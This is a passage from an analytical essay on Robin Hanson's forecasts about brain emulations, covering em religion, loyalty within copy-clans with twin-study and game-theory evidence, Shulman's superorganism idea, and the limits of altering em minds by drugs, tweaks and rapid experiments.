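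Ems might have less use for such signals. Teammates who could read the surface of one another's minds would not need to infer loyalty from diet, and members of a clan would already know one another's temperament. Rituals could still create good feeling, but a weekly meeting or team song might do this as well as a religious service.

Religion may also help strangers trust each other. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* describes a theory that Christianity and Islam spread because they taught people to treat strangers fairly. The experimental evidence is mixed. *Religious Pro-Sociality* describes an experiment in which reminders of religion made Protestants contribute more to a common fund and Catholics contribute less. *The Influence of Divine Rewards and Punishments on Religious Prosociality* cites evidence that believers in a forgiving God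 cheated more often on a quiz. Even if belief in watchful gods kept farmers honest, ems would have recordings, clans liable for their members' actions, and simulated loyalty tests to keep them honest.

Some religious practices would be expensive or difficult for ems. If an em who earned 10 percent above its running costs rested one day in seven while its rivals worked, it would earn only about 94 percent of those costs (1.1 × 6/7). It could afford the day off only if rest improved its work on the other six days, or if many working copies were made from one rested em. An em running at a thousand times human speed would experience about 19 years between one calendar Sunday and the next, so ems would need their own religious calendar. Ems who ran at different speeds could not easily worship together.

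Copying would also force believers to rethink doctrine. Hanson asks whether copies share the sins of the em they came from, and whether an em sins by creating a spur that foreseeably does wrong. Believers would also have to decide whether each copy has its own soul, and whether someone who marries one copy is married to the others. Hanson is confident that religions would adapt, since most major ones are thousands of years old and have survived enormous social changes. He adds that very intelligent ems might demand more consistent doctrines.

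One reader doubted Hanson's 2010 suggestion that religious ems would more readily accept deletion, arguing that believers are often less accepting of death than people suppose and that some would worry about damnation. An em who thought each spur had a soul might refuse to make any, so employers would copy someone else. Competition would favor religions that treated the end of a spur as a minor matter, a view many existing churches might find hard to accept.

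### Separating the two causes

Before ems exist, researchers could follow people who lose income but remain safe, as in a recession in a country with generous welfare. They could compare them with people whose incomes hold steady while crime or war makes them less safe. If only the second group became more religious and deferential, Hanson's forecast that low wages would bring back these values would look doubtful. To test whether selection would favor believers, researchers could measure religious belief and practice separately among the best performers in many occupations.

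An experimenter could test whether low pay makes ems religious by giving some copies of one secular original subsistence wages and others a generous income, while keeping both groups equally safe. At a thousand times human speed, fifty years of experience would take about 18 days. Records of the wider population could show whether most devout ems were copied from people who were already devout when scanned, which would point to selection by employers, or belonged to clans with secular founders that became devout later. Later conversions would mean that something about em life was causing them, and the experiment could show whether it was low pay.

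## Whether copies of one person would be loyal to one another

Much of Hanson's forecast depends on clans, which he expects to pay for their members' training, stop members from underbidding one another and answer for those who break the law. None of this would work well if copies of the same person cheated each other whenever they could, so this part of the forecast relies on his prediction that ems would trust their clans more than people now trust an identical twin.

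According to the book's chapter summaries, clans would do much of what banks, unions, insurers and political parties do today. They would raise money, negotiate with employers, shop for their members and represent them in politics. Alexander's *Book Review* quotes Hanson calling the clan "a natural candidate unit" for many legal and financial purposes. Alexander imagines a pilot complaining to a copy of Elon Musk about power cuts, and the copy promising to raise the matter with the "Council of Musks".

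Hanson used to be less sure. In a 1994 essay, he wrote that some copy families might fight constantly, and he advised readers who hoped to be widely copied to ask themselves, "Can you get along with people like yourself?"

### Why an em might trust its clan

Two copies remember the same life up to the moment they split, so each knows the other's habits, fears and weaknesses. This makes them easy for each other to predict, but not necessarily trustworthy. For example, an em who knows it would steal for a large enough sum also knows that its copies would.

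Clans would also share a reputation, and lenders and courts could strengthen this pressure. In the 1994 essay, Hanson suggests that lenders might refuse every member of a family if one had deliberately defaulted, and that courts might hold all copies responsible for what any one of them did. He adds that families could buy insurance against any resulting fines.

Joint liability would give a clan a strong reason to control its members, but it would give each member very little reason to behave. Suppose a clan has n members who share any fine equally. A member who gains g from a crime that costs the clan F comes out ahead if

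g > F ÷ n

If a clan of a million members split a $1 million fine equally, the thief would pay only $1. A big clan would therefore need members who cared about one another, or a good way to catch and punish those who did not.

Hanson expects clans to try to stop their members from arguing or competing, partly by keeping them apart. A party or an office would usually include only one em from each clan, which would also keep friendships and romances simpler. These precautions suggest he doesn't expect trust between copies to survive close contact on its own.

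### Hamilton's rule

Biologists have a standard explanation of why animals make sacrifices for relatives. Under a rule that William Hamilton published in 1964, natural selection favors helping a relative when

r × B > C

Here C is the number of future offspring the helper gives up, B is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r averages 0.5, and for identical twins it is 1. Suppose that the helper gives up two offspring and the relative gains three. For a sibling, r × B is 1.5, which is less than C, so selection works against helping. For an identical twin it is 3, which is more than C, so selection favors helping.

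Copies would also have a relatedness of 1, but this doesn't mean they would accept any sacrifice that helped the clan more than it harmed them. Hamilton's rule describes which behavior spreads over many generations, not how a person decides what to do. Human minds evolved among parents, siblings and cousins. Identical twins come from only about one pregnancy in 250, so selection has had little chance to fit human feelings to a relatedness of 1.

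People cannot see one another's genes, so they rely on cues such as resemblance, growing up together and emotional closeness. Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar (2013), in *Going That Extra Mile*, found that people traveled further to see closer kin. After controlling for emotional closeness, they found that relatedness made no difference among distant relatives, but that people still made an extra effort to see parents, children and siblings.

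A copy would give an em mixed cues of kinship. It would have the em's voice and remember the same mother, but the two would not remember growing up together, as twins do. An em might see a new copy as a close relative, or as a stranger who knew too much about it.

### A dilemma between fresh copies

Economists use a game called the prisoner's dilemma to study cooperation. Suppose an em has just split, and the two copies sit in separate rooms. Each must choose once, without talking to the other, whether to cooperate or cheat. The table shows how many days of leisure each would win.

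| | Other copy cooperates | Other copy cheats |
|---|---|---|
| This copy cooperates | 3 each | 0 for this copy, 5 for the other |
| This copy cheats | 5 for this copy, 0 for the other | 1 each |

A selfish player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Copies might cooperate if they cared about each other. Suppose an em values its copy's leisure at *a* times its own. If it expects the other to cooperate, it values cooperating at 3 + 3*a* and cheating at 5, so it cooperates only if *a* is above 2/3. If it expects the other to cheat, it values cooperating at 5*a* and cheating at 1 + *a*, so it cooperates only if *a* is above 1/4. An em that set *a* equal to its relatedness to its copy, which is 1, would always cooperate. A sibling who used a weight of 0.5 would cheat a partner it expected to cooperate.

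Even selfish copies might cooperate, because they think so much alike. If p is the chance that the other copy makes the same choice, cooperating wins 3p days on average and cheating wins p + 5(1 − p). Cooperating therefore looks better when p is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. For two copies who split a minute ago and face identical rooms, p should easily be higher than that.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Some object that one copy's choice does not cause the other's, so each copy would win more by cheating, whatever the other does. Two copies of someone who found this objection convincing would both cheat. Copies are likely to make the same choice because they are alike, but whether they cheat depends on their temperament and beliefs.

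Caring and similarity would work best together. For ems who accept the reasoning from similarity, the condition for cooperating becomes

2p(1 + a) > 5(1 − p)(1 − a)

If a is 1/4, p only has to be above 60 percent. But a and p would probably both fall as copies spent time apart. In Alexander's imaginary future, some Musks split off in 2105 and others in 2120, and only the later ones remember the years that shaped their views. Hanson lists clan fragmentation as one possible variation on his main scenario.

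Twins give some idea of how similar people can be without sharing memories. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* studied 53 identical pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 pairs of unrelated same-age siblings. The children, aged 7 to 13, answered questions on their own and then tried to coordinate their answers without discussion. Identical twins agreed most. Scientific American's *Fair Play in the Genes* reports on a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. The lowest offer one identical twin would accept helped predict the other's, but this was not true of fraternal twins.

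The similarity between copies can help them compete as well as cooperate. An em bargaining with its copy would have a good idea of the lowest offer the copy would accept, and could offer exactly that.

### Jobs and spouses

The prisoner's dilemma is a fairly easy test for copies, because both can gain if they cooperate. A dispute over a job or spouse that only one of them can have is a harder test. If Hanson's contract lawyer agreed to be copied, for example, she would keep her job and her spouse, and the copy would be single despite remembering the wedding.

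If having the spouse is worth V to each copy, the one who gives way loses V and the other gains V. An em who cared about its copy even slightly less than about itself would not give way. Similarity makes the conflict harder to resolve, because one copy has to yield and the other has to accept, but two ems who think alike may both insist on their claim or both politely withdraw.

An em could avoid much of this by deciding before the split, when it does not know which copy it will be. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson points out that ems can agree to the terms of a copy's life before making it. The em could let a coin toss decide who keeps the spouse, and both copies would remember agreeing to accept the result, though the spouse might object. But no agreement could cover every promotion, invention or new love affair over the next fifty years.

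Some agreements would also be much easier to make than to keep. Alexander describes a pension plan in which thousands of copies pool their savings. At retirement, one copy chosen at random keeps the money and the rest disappear. Every copy might like the plan when it joined, but after the draw nearly all of them would have a strong reason to back out.

Large stakes seem to make people less cooperative. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) examines a British game show that ended in a version of the dilemma, often for very large prizes. Contestants cooperated less when more money was at stake. Older contestants cooperated more, which is an encouraging sign for cooperation among ems with fifty or more years of experience. But the contestants, unlike copies of one person, were unrelated, and they knew a television audience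 was watching.

### How loyal are identical twins?

Identical twins are the nearest thing to copies that we can study now. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma game. The identical twins cooperated more often and kept cooperation going for longer. *Genetic Relatedness, Emotional Closeness and Physical Aggression* cites national survey data on 28,169 sibling relationships, in which identical twins were also more likely than fraternal twins to be strongly attached to each other.

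Sacrifice is a stricter test of loyalty. *Altruistic Behavior among Twins* (Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues, 2017) reports a telephone survey of 1,443 middle-aged and older twins in the Spanish region of Murcia. The twins rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that they would sacrifice their own life to save their twin's. Identical twins averaged 7.91 and same-sex fraternal twins 7.44.

That gap is less than a fifth of a standard deviation, although identical twins are twice as closely related as fraternal twins. Women scored about one point higher than men, so a twin's sex mattered more than whether the pair was identical. The survey cannot test Hamilton's rule precisely, because it asked about agreement with a statement and most people in both groups gave high scores. But it suggests that doubling relatedness adds only a little to a strong family bond. Tornero and colleagues also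 asked about hitting someone who threatened or insulted the twin, and found no clear difference between the two kinds of pair.

They also checked whether people were simply behaving as they thought identical twins should. The 152 people whose families had mistaken them for fraternal twins averaged 7.86, almost the same as identical twins whose families had known the truth. Actual similarity seems to matter more than the label, which bodes well for loyalty in clans whose members remain alike.

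Feelings of closeness may explain the difference. *Sharing genes fosters identity fusion and altruism* (Vázquez, Gómez and colleagues, 2017) reports three studies of twins from the same region. In the first, 190 people rated statements such as "I am one with my twin" from 0 to 10. Identical twins averaged 7.97 and fraternal twins 7.01, and this feeling statistically accounted for identical twins' greater wish for contact. In the later studies, of 482 and 226 people, identical twins were also more willing to forgive a twin who had let them down and to make sacrifices.

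However, most of the gap in the first study came from brother-sister twins. Same-sex fraternal twins averaged 7.76, only 0.21 below identical twins. They are the better comparison for ems, since copies would normally be the same sex. The small difference suggests that being nearly identical adds little to the closeness of two people who grew up together.

Identical twins can also be rivals. Loh and Elliott (1998), in *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, gave 31 identical and 24 fraternal pairs in Singapore, aged seven to nine, a game in which they pulled a device to win marbles. When the children had to take turns winning, fraternal twins competed more, as the researchers had expected. When every success rewarded both children, identical twins competed much more, quarreling over who got which end of the apparatus.

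Loh and Elliott suggest that identical twins may have no settled order of dominance. Two copies would have the same problem, since neither would at first be older, stronger or more experienced. This supports Hanson's view that clans should keep members apart, or at least give them clearly different roles. *Social Support and Strain Across Close Relationships* also notes that twins' relationships tend to be more intense than other siblings', in both conflict and support.

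Unlike copies, twins who grow up together don't have the same memories. Twins who grew up apart and met as adults are a closer parallel to an em meeting its copy. Tornero and colleagues cite research in which reunited identical twins felt closer and more familiar to each other than reunited fraternal twins did. People who search for a lost twin probably want to like them, so this research may exaggerate how well copies would get along.

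The twin studies make it plausible that most copies would like each other and cooperate more than ordinary siblings do. They give much weaker support to the idea that millions of ems, who would never have met most of the other members of their clan, would trust it with their savings, votes and legal liability.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman expects competition to create far more loyalty among copies than twins now show. He uses the word "superorganism" for a group of related ems whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He compared such groups to the social insects in a talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010).

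Hanson's argument begins with what a group of copies can do if its members do not mind being deleted. It can replace tired workers with fresh copies, or train a thousand copies in different ways, keep the best and erase the rest. It can also develop a valuable skill and limit the number of copies to keep the skill's price from collapsing, without needing patents to restrain its members. Ems who cared mainly about themselves would try to escape deletion, or would sell the skill for their own profit.

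When wages barely cover running costs, a small advantage is enough for one clan to displace another. If one clan has to spend 3 percent of its income guarding copies who might run away and a devoted clan spends nothing, the devoted clan can work for 3 percent less, and its rival could then no longer afford its hardware. The same logic underlies Hamilton's rule, but copying would let selection act in months instead of over thousands of generations.

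Some people might already have attitudes that would make them loyal to their copies. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman notes that the survey question concerns a person's successor, not a "copy-sibling", who split off earlier and has a separate life. A philosopher might happily step into the machine but refuse to die so that a copy-sibling could use the hardware.

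A copy need not hold an unusual view of identity to sacrifice itself. Shulman observes that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her projects.

He also argues that selfish ems would have reason to make their successors unselfish. Suppose A cares only about its own future selves and is about to split into B and C. A cares equally about both. If B could later gain one day of leisure by making C lose three, A would want B to refuse. So A should want B and C to care about each other as much as about themselves, even though B might otherwise care only about itself. For this to work, A would need a way to change its successors' values before the split, when they could not yet object.

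Shulman's most alarming example is a country that could destroy another in a surprise attack but would lose 90 percent of its own population to retaliation. Citizens concerned for themselves would see a 90 percent chance of death, while members of a superorganism might see a temporary loss of copies. If their economy could double every month, as Hanson expects, they could replace those lost in a little over three months.

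The superorganism Shulman describes goes well beyond Hanson's forecast. Its members would give up lives they were enjoying whenever the group had a better use for the hardware. Hanson's ems accept the end of a short-lived copy, but they still have their own contracts, friends and interests.

Hanson thinks property rights and contracts would provide most of these benefits, and he replies with the example of farmers. Farmers have long faced starvation if they could not live off their land, and most accepted this without devotion to any superorganism. An em could likewise agree, before it was created, that its life would end when it could no longer pay. Ems would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other clans, so applying the same rules within a clan would cost little extra.

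Hanson also doubts that anyone could make ems much more loyal without weakening them in other ways. Genetic and cultural evolution have long been fitting people into loyal teams, so a further push might reduce something else, such as mental agility. A mind's values also may not be stored separately from its other parts, in which case an operator could not simply hold them constant while the rest changed. Copies who adapted to different jobs might then develop different values as a side effect.

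One of Hanson's readers argued that copies who all believed the individual comes first would share their values perfectly, but each would still want to save itself. A superorganism needs members who put the group first, so whether copies could form one depends heavily on which people become ems.

Hanson's reply is convincing for ems who would keep a promise to end. But a contract has to be enforced against an em who changes its mind, and an em facing deletion has little to lose. Clans whose members did not need guarding would have an advantage, if loyalty did not make them worse at their jobs. Competition would therefore probably push ems some way towards Shulman's picture, at least within clans. Hanson partly agrees, since he expects workers copied from one highly trained em to coordinate somewhat more easily, but he sees no reason for this to extend much further.

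### Clan against team

Loyalty to a clan would also compete with loyalty to co-workers. Hanson thinks ems would feel so secure in their clan that they would put most of their energy into identifying with their job and team. *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) likewise predicts that ems would base their identity more on their particular team. Many ems would spend their free time with teammates and retire or end when their teammates did. Each new team would quickly develop its own culture, which would make a clan's advice less useful.

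If affection grows from shared experience, an em could easily come to care more about its teammates than about copies it had never met. Suppose a clan told its members to hold out for higher pay, and one em knew this would cost its team the contract. The clan might have raised the money for its training, but its spouse and friends would be on the team. Hanson expects clans to buy shares in the firms where their members work, which would reduce such conflicts by giving the clan a reason to want the team to succeed.

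Firms would worry about the opposite problem, that ems would favor their clan at work. Suppose a manager receives 1 percent of the firm's profits and gives a copy's welfare 0.7 times the weight it gives its own. The manager can hire a copy for whom the job is worth 10, or a stranger who would earn the firm 100 more. Choosing the copy costs the manager 1 but brings satisfaction worth 7. A weight of 0.7 is just enough to make copies cooperate in the dilemma above, so the feelings that held a clan together could also lead its members to hire copies at the firm's expense.

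Hanson therefore expects ems to need strong policies against nepotism. He thinks nepotism would be especially damaging among experts, because outsiders could not easily tell whether an engineer had approved a design on its merits or because a copy of that engineer had drawn it. As a result, ems might rely less on professional experts. He also expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate many firms and cities, wasting resources on lobbying and frequent policy changes.

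Powerful clans could also be hard on their own members. Mark Weiner argues in Cato Unbound that when the state is weak, people turn to clans to solve legal and social problems, while a strong state protects them as individuals and "not merely as cousins". An unhappy human can sometimes leave a family and start again among strangers, but an em would always be a copy of its original, and other clans might not accept it. If its clan controlled its credit, insurance and legal defense, an em might obey out of fear, which outsiders could easily mistake for loyalty.

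### Testing loyalty

Twin researchers could learn more by raising the stakes. They could have identical twins and same-sex fraternal twins compete for a large prize that only one can win, and see whether each pair keeps an agreement they made beforehand. Hiding the partner's identity in some rounds would show whether twins cooperate because they care about each other or because they think alike.

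Experiments on ems could be much more exact. An operator could make many pairs of copies of one em, let the copies live apart for an hour, a year or fifty years, and then give them the same dilemma. Some pairs could be rivals for a job. If cooperation collapsed after a few years apart, clans would need contracts and police to hold together. Researchers could use court records to check whether ems stole less often from their own clans than from others, after allowing for clans that settled disputes privately.

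A clan could test whether Shulman or Hanson was closer to the truth by giving members who had agreed to end an apparently secret chance to keep running at the clan's expense. Hanson's ems might need a contract and a guard to stop them from taking it. Members of Shulman's superorganism would report the security hole and end on schedule.

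## How far em minds could be altered

Hanson expects operators to find useful ways to alter em brains, but he thinks that most of the changes would be small, and his whole method depends on this assumption. A clan might try to make unreliable members more loyal, for example, and an employer might alter a worker who daydreamed or who fell in love at a bad time.

### Choosing, training, tweaking and redesign

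An employer who wanted a more patient accountant could look for one among the people already scanned. Copying that accountant could make a very rare kind of person common, but it would never produce an em unlike any human.

The employer could also teach an impatient accountant to slow down. Training is limited to what a human brain can learn, but ems would have centuries to learn it, and their culture could change too. Hanson argues in *How Culturally Plastic?* that a few centuries were enough for farmers' descendants to accept schools, factories and elections. Typical ems would experience thousands of years during the em era.

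Some tweaks might do no more than a drug does, but Hanson also allows fairly large ones. According to the book's chapter summaries, ems might expand or reduce particular brain regions. Bayesian Investor reads the book as accepting tweaks that at most double an em's IQ before further gains become hard to find. An IQ of 200 is 6.7 standard deviations above average, which we would expect in about one person in 75 billion. Hanson's claim that ems would stay near the human range is therefore easier to defend for their temperament than for their ability.

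Redesign would change how the parts of a mind work together, which Hanson assumes nobody could do early in the em era.

| Method | What it changes | How far it could move ems |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Which people employers copy | Not outside the human range, but rare types could become common |
| Training and culture | Skills, habits and beliefs | As far as a human brain can learn in a few centuries |
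| Tweaking | The strength of an existing drive or ability | To the edge of the range on most traits, and further in combination |
| Redesign | How parts of the mind work together | No clear limit |

An em's traits could each be within the human range, yet combine in a way no human's do. Suppose each tweak moves a different trait to a level found in one person in a hundred, and the traits are unrelated. After five tweaks, the combination would occur in one person in ten billion, and after ten, almost certainly no human would ever have had it.

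### Why Hanson expects small changes

In the email exchange *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) thinks the brain is like a set of dozens of old financial programs received as raw machine instructions, without the readable code or the programmers' notes. Anyone could run them, but building one good general program out of them would be very hard.

Rafal Smigrodzki objected that brains are modular. He argued that a few hundred electrodes and some software can move a limb while bypassing the spinal cord and several brain structures, and that with an em, researchers could also read the state of every cell. Hanson replied that one example did not show that brains were more modular than ordinary software, which programmers often fail to modernize.

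The Overcoming Bias post *How Does Brain Code Differ?* explains why brains might be so tangled. A programmer who needs a new function can start with a blank file. Brain tissue takes up space and uses energy, so evolution could add a function only by growing more brain, deleting something old, or making existing parts do more. Over a very long time this produced compact, well-organized systems whose parts depend on one another, so changing one part is likely to disturb others.

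But the same essay notes that brains survive local damage well, perhaps because they have spare capacity. If so, an employer could cut it. Artificial neural networks also have many interdependent parts, and engineers can shrink them without fully understanding them. Song Han and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, removed about nine in ten connections from an image-recognition network and retrained it with no loss of accuracy. Brains may have less to spare, since evolution favored economy much more strongly than the network's designers did.

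In another exchange, Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, agreed with Hanson that the midbrain and the structures below it are tangled and largely fixed by genes, but thought the cortex probably ran one fairly uniform learning process. He quotes Hanson's argument that even 100 megabytes of tangled code could take a very long time to work out. If Smigrodzki is right, researchers might learn to redesign ems' reasoning well before their sleep, fear and desire, which depend heavily on the midbrain and lower structures. Existing drugs can already weaken desires, however, which is much easier than redesigning them.

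### What would last and what might shrink

According to the chapter summaries, the most entrenched features of human minds would last longest, namely those that support social interaction, embody shared standards, or are common to most mammals. An em could not easily change the first two kinds on its own. For example, if it stopped laughing or showing hurt, its teammates would misread it. Features common to most mammals are so old that much of the brain has evolved around them.

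In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient whose case shows how heavily work depends on such features. Surgeons had removed a tumor and part of the frontal lobes from the patient, an accountant known as EVR. He still scored very well on intelligence tests but could no longer make sensible everyday decisions. He lost jobs, went bankrupt and divorced. An employer who tested a similar change in an em for an hour might consider it harmless.

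Hanson predicts that ems would care less about sex and parenting. Both are also common to mammals, so his forecast makes sense only if ems can keep these old capacities but rarely want to use them. He expects interest in art to weaken too, and it seems more vulnerable to change, although he expects ems to sing together more than people do now.

Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, expects these limits to loosen over time as researchers find gradually larger useful changes. Each change would have to make ems more productive in existing jobs and relationships, so minds and jobs would change together in small steps. A sudden break with human nature is therefore unlikely, but em minds could still become very different from human ones over many such steps.

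Bostrom and Sandberg, in *The Wisdom of Nature*, suggest checking any proposed enhancement by asking why evolution has not already made the change. A good answer might be that conditions have changed since the trait evolved, that evolution favored something we do not want, or that it had no way to reach the better design. Without such an answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback. Employers would have at least a partial answer for each of the three tweaks Alexander proposes.

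### Reduced sexuality

In a passage Alexander quotes in *Book Review*, Hanson says ems might suppress sexuality with tweaks that work like castration, perhaps with a switch to turn the effect off. He thinks many of the most productive ems might accept this. In the book's *Introduction*, he says unequal demand for male and female workers could also encourage asexuality. Alexander thinks employers would use such tweaks almost immediately, since a high enough dose of Paxil, an antidepressant, can already produce the effect.

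The drug does often have this effect. In *Incidence of Sexual Dysfunction Associated with Antidepressant Agents*, Angel Montejo and colleagues (2001) followed 1,022 patients who had previously had normal sexual function. About 71 percent of those taking Paxil reported sexual problems, including difficulty with orgasm as well as loss of desire.

In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, Christelle Langley and colleagues (2023) gave 66 healthy people either a similar drug, an antidepressant, or a placebo for at least three weeks. The drug made people less responsive to feedback when they were learning which choices were rewarded, but it did not affect their attention or memory. Such a drug could make workers worse at learning from customers' reactions.

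A more precise tweak might avoid this. In the Testosterone Trials, US researchers gave older men with low testosterone a hormone gel or a placebo for a year. The gel increased sexual desire but did not improve memory in men with memory problems, which suggests that the two can change separately. The career of Zheng He, a eunuch who commanded China's great fleets in the early fifteenth century, also suggests that castration need not prevent difficult work.

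Evolution had a reason to preserve sexual desire that employers would not share, so a tweak to reduce it is plausible, but it might not earn them much. A spur that lasts an hour has little time for romance, and a manager who lasts for decades might work better with a stable marriage. If Hanson's switch worked, employers could get the benefits of suppressing desire without losing those of a stable marriage.

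### Permanent stimulants

Alexander also expects employers to give every worker the equivalent of a better Adderall, a stimulant used to treat attention disorders. Ems would have no bodies for it to harm, and operators could restore an addicted em from a backup. They could also confine the effect to one part of the brain, and would raise the dose if an em began to think about philosophy while drafting a contract.

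In healthy adults, existing stimulants have much weaker effects than this suggests. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Carl Roberts and colleagues, 2020) combined placebo-controlled trials of single doses. Modafinil improved overall performance on mental tests by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by 0.21. Amphetamine, the type of drug in Adderall, had no clear effect.

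Complex problems are a better test of Alexander's prediction. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy people the same three drugs or a placebo on different occasions. Participants had to choose the most valuable set of items that fit within a knapsack's weight limit. On the drugs they spent longer and tried more moves, but their knapsacks were worth less on average. People who had done best on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. Some of that fall was probably chance, since an unusually good result is hard to repeat, but it suggests that giving these drugs to the world's best workers could make their work worse.

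For *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017), Andreas Franke and colleagues had 39 players play timed games against a computer. The drugs did not clearly improve results overall, partly because players thought for longer and ran out of time. When games lost on time were excluded, methylphenidate and modafinil helped. This finding could be useful to an employer of ems, who could give an em more time by running it faster, though that would cost more.

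Single-dose trials are a good guide to how a drug would affect spurs, because each new copy could start with its first dose and would never build up tolerance. People who take a drug for years can build up tolerance, so the trials are a poor guide for them.

Hanson replied to Alexander that breaks and wandering minds are part of being productive. He thinks Alexander himself would not get much more done if he took drugs to make his mind wander less and forget about sex. Recent research gives this only moderate support. *"Give me a break!"* (Albulescu et al., 2022) combined 22 samples from studies of breaks of up to ten minutes. The breaks made people feel more energetic and less tired but had no clear overall effect on performance. Longer breaks helped more, and demanding mental tasks seemed to need more than ten minutes' recovery. So people who do such work may need real rest, as Hanson thinks,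 but an em's operator could often supply it by starting a rested copy.

Mind-wandering is harder to replace, because the worker may have a useful idea while doing it. Shelly Gable and colleagues (2019), in *When the Muses Strike*, asked professional writers and physicists to record their best idea each day. About a fifth of the important ideas came while they were doing and thinking about something else. That doesn't necessarily make wandering unusually productive, because people spend so much time doing it. Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert (2010), in *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind*, found that people's minds were wandering in nearly half of the moments they sampled.

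Experimental results also conflict on whether mind wandering helps creativity. Benjamin Baird and colleagues (2012), in *Inspired by Distraction*, found that people gave better answers when they returned to a creative problem after an easy task that let their minds wander. Samuel Murray and colleagues (2021), in *What Are the Benefits of Mind Wandering to Creativity?*, did not find this benefit.

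Employers would therefore have some reason to give stimulants to ems who check forms, if software has not taken over that work, and much less reason to give them to ems who design products.

### Control of the reward system

Alexander's third tweak is "wireheading", or directly stimulating the parts of the brain that make an experience rewarding. He thinks questions about leisure would stop mattering if ems controlled their own reward, but that ems would be worse off than slaves if their bosses controlled it.

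Animal experiments show how powerful direct brain stimulation could be. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains. Later researchers found that some rats with limited time to eat chose stimulation over food until they starved. In *Rat navigation guided by remote control* (2002), Sanjiv Talwar and colleagues controlled the stimulation themselves. They signaled a rat to turn by stimulating the part of its brain that receives input from its whiskers, then rewarded it through another electrode when it obeyed. An operator with a laptop could steer rats up ladders and through open, brightly lit places that rats normally avoid.

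In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her brain to treat chronic pain. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the control. An em who controlled its own reward might likewise stop working, so employers would want to control the reward themselves.

An employer who could control an em's feelings of reward would still have to know when to reward it. In the oarsman parable, a harsher whip does not help the boss see who rowed well, and a stronger reward would not either. A programmer rewarded for each error fixed might create errors to fix, and a stronger reward would increase the temptation. Reward control, like pain, would work best where employers could easily check the result.

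Changing the brain's response to reward can also have unwanted effects. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) studied 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease, some of whom took drugs that imitate dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation. About 17 percent of those on the drugs had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or sex, compared with 7 percent of the others. An employer would presumably prefer ems who found good work rewarding in itself. But that reward would have to depend on the em's judgment of its work, which may require something closer to a redesign than a tweak.

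### How fast researchers could experiment

All this evidence comes from drugs and electrodes that affect far more of the brain than researchers intend. Researchers could alter ems far more precisely. In the comments on Caplan's review, a reader, Tom West, suggested keeping ems' intellect and removing their self-awareness. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be removed to do this. West replied that researchers would soon learn far more, because they would have "an infinite number of beings to experiment upon". *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online discussion, likewise argues that emulations would be easy to improve and that employers would use the improved versions.

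Smigrodzki, who spent years looking for genes that help wire part of the brain, says that altering a mouse and measuring the result takes between six months and two years, whereas a programmer can change some code and see the first results in five minutes. He is comparing neuroscience with AI research, but he expects neuroscience to speed up too once researchers can load brain circuits onto computers. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* also predicts that accurate emulations will let researchers run some experiments digitally before trying them on living subjects.

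Researchers need about 1,100 people in each of two groups to reliably detect an effect as small as modafinil's. At a thousand times human speed, an operator could run 2,200 copies of one em, half of them tweaked, through an eight-hour shift in about half a minute. Fewer copies might be enough, because they would start out identical. At the same speed, a test of how a tweak affected five years of relationships with co-workers would take less than two days.

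*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the first human emulations would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, so an early trial of the shift would cost at least $350 million. Once an em cost $20 an hour, the same trial would cost about $350,000.

Testing alone could change em minds substantially, even if the brain is as tangled as Hanson thinks. If researchers had 1,000 useful tweaks, the number Hanson uses in his wage estimate, a billion ems could run the eight-hour trial on every pair of tweaks in about nine hours of their own time, and on every group of three in about four months. They could never test all of the more than 10²³ groups of ten, but they could add one tweak at a time and keep whatever helped, much as breeders turned wolves into dogs without knowing genetics.

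Hanson answers that extra research brings diminishing gains, as the title of Overcoming Bias' *Researcher Returns Diminish* suggests. Alexander complains in his review that Hanson supports this with a study of government spending on crop research, which may not apply to other fields. The gains would also have to diminish very quickly for Hanson's limits to hold, because ems working at a thousand times human speed would do two thousand years of research in two calendar years. Fast experiments make his limits on tweaks look doubtful for much of the em era. His doubts about redesign are stronger, because a successful redesign may need many changes that are useless or harmful until all of them are in place.

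### A tweak that saves 10 percent

A tweak that makes ems slightly cheaper to run could spread very quickly. Suppose an em costs 100 to run and earns 101, ignoring training costs. Researchers then cut the running cost to 90 by removing some brain activity the job does not need. Tweaked ems can work for 99, pay the researchers 5 percent of their wages, and still have about 4 left over. An unaltered em who accepted 99 would not cover its running cost.

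The clan could tweak one copy, test it, and start every new spur from that version, so it would not need to persuade or retrain its existing workers. If each spur lasted no more than a day, the clan could replace all its spurs within a day of their experience, which is about a minute and a half of clock time at typical em speeds.

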